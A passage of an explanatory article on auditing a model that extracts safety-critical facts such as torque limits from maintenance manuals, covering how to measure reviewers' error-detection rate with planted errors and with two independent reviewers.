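If the extraction model decides which facts are critical, it may label a torque limit as a general description, and the limit will probably escape review. It's safer for an engineer to mark the manual's critical sections before the extraction starts. Automatic checks can then add suspicious facts from other sections to the list for human review, but they shouldn't remove critical facts from it.

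### Measuring the reviewers

To calculate that upper bound, a company needs to know d, the share of errors its reviewers notice. The standard way to measure d is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The EU's draft Annex 22 would have manufacturers monitor the people who review a model's output, which gives them a reason to do this.

Suppose the company plants 50 errors among the 1,500 critical facts. The reviewers find 40 of these and also 24 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the number of real errors still in the database is about

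real errors found × planted errors missed ÷ planted errors found = 24 × 10 ÷ 40 = 6

With only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%, so between 3 and 12 errors could remain. Even three would justify another round of review when lives depend on the limits.

The company can also estimate how many errors remain without planting any, by having two reviewers work separately. Suppose one finds 20 real errors, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or 75%. If the second reviewer also found 75% of all the errors, there are 18 ÷ 0.75, or 24, in total. The two lists together contain 23 different errors, so about one remains. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because both reviewers will miss the same ones. It also doesn't account for a caution on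 a page that neither of them opened.

Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that models make. Changing 45 Nm to 450 Nm tests very little, since almost anyone would notice the change. Better tests are a limit that belongs to a different bolt, "shall" changed to "should", or a missing "unless" clause. The reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not where or how many. The errors should also be rare, because people who expect one on every page will read more carefully than they normally do.

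The company also needs a complete list of the planted errors so that it can remove them all before the database goes into use. It should run the test on a copy, so that a planted error everyone missed can't reach a mechanic. On the same copy, it can delete some correct entries, such as the 45 Nm maximum, and see whether the reviewers notice.
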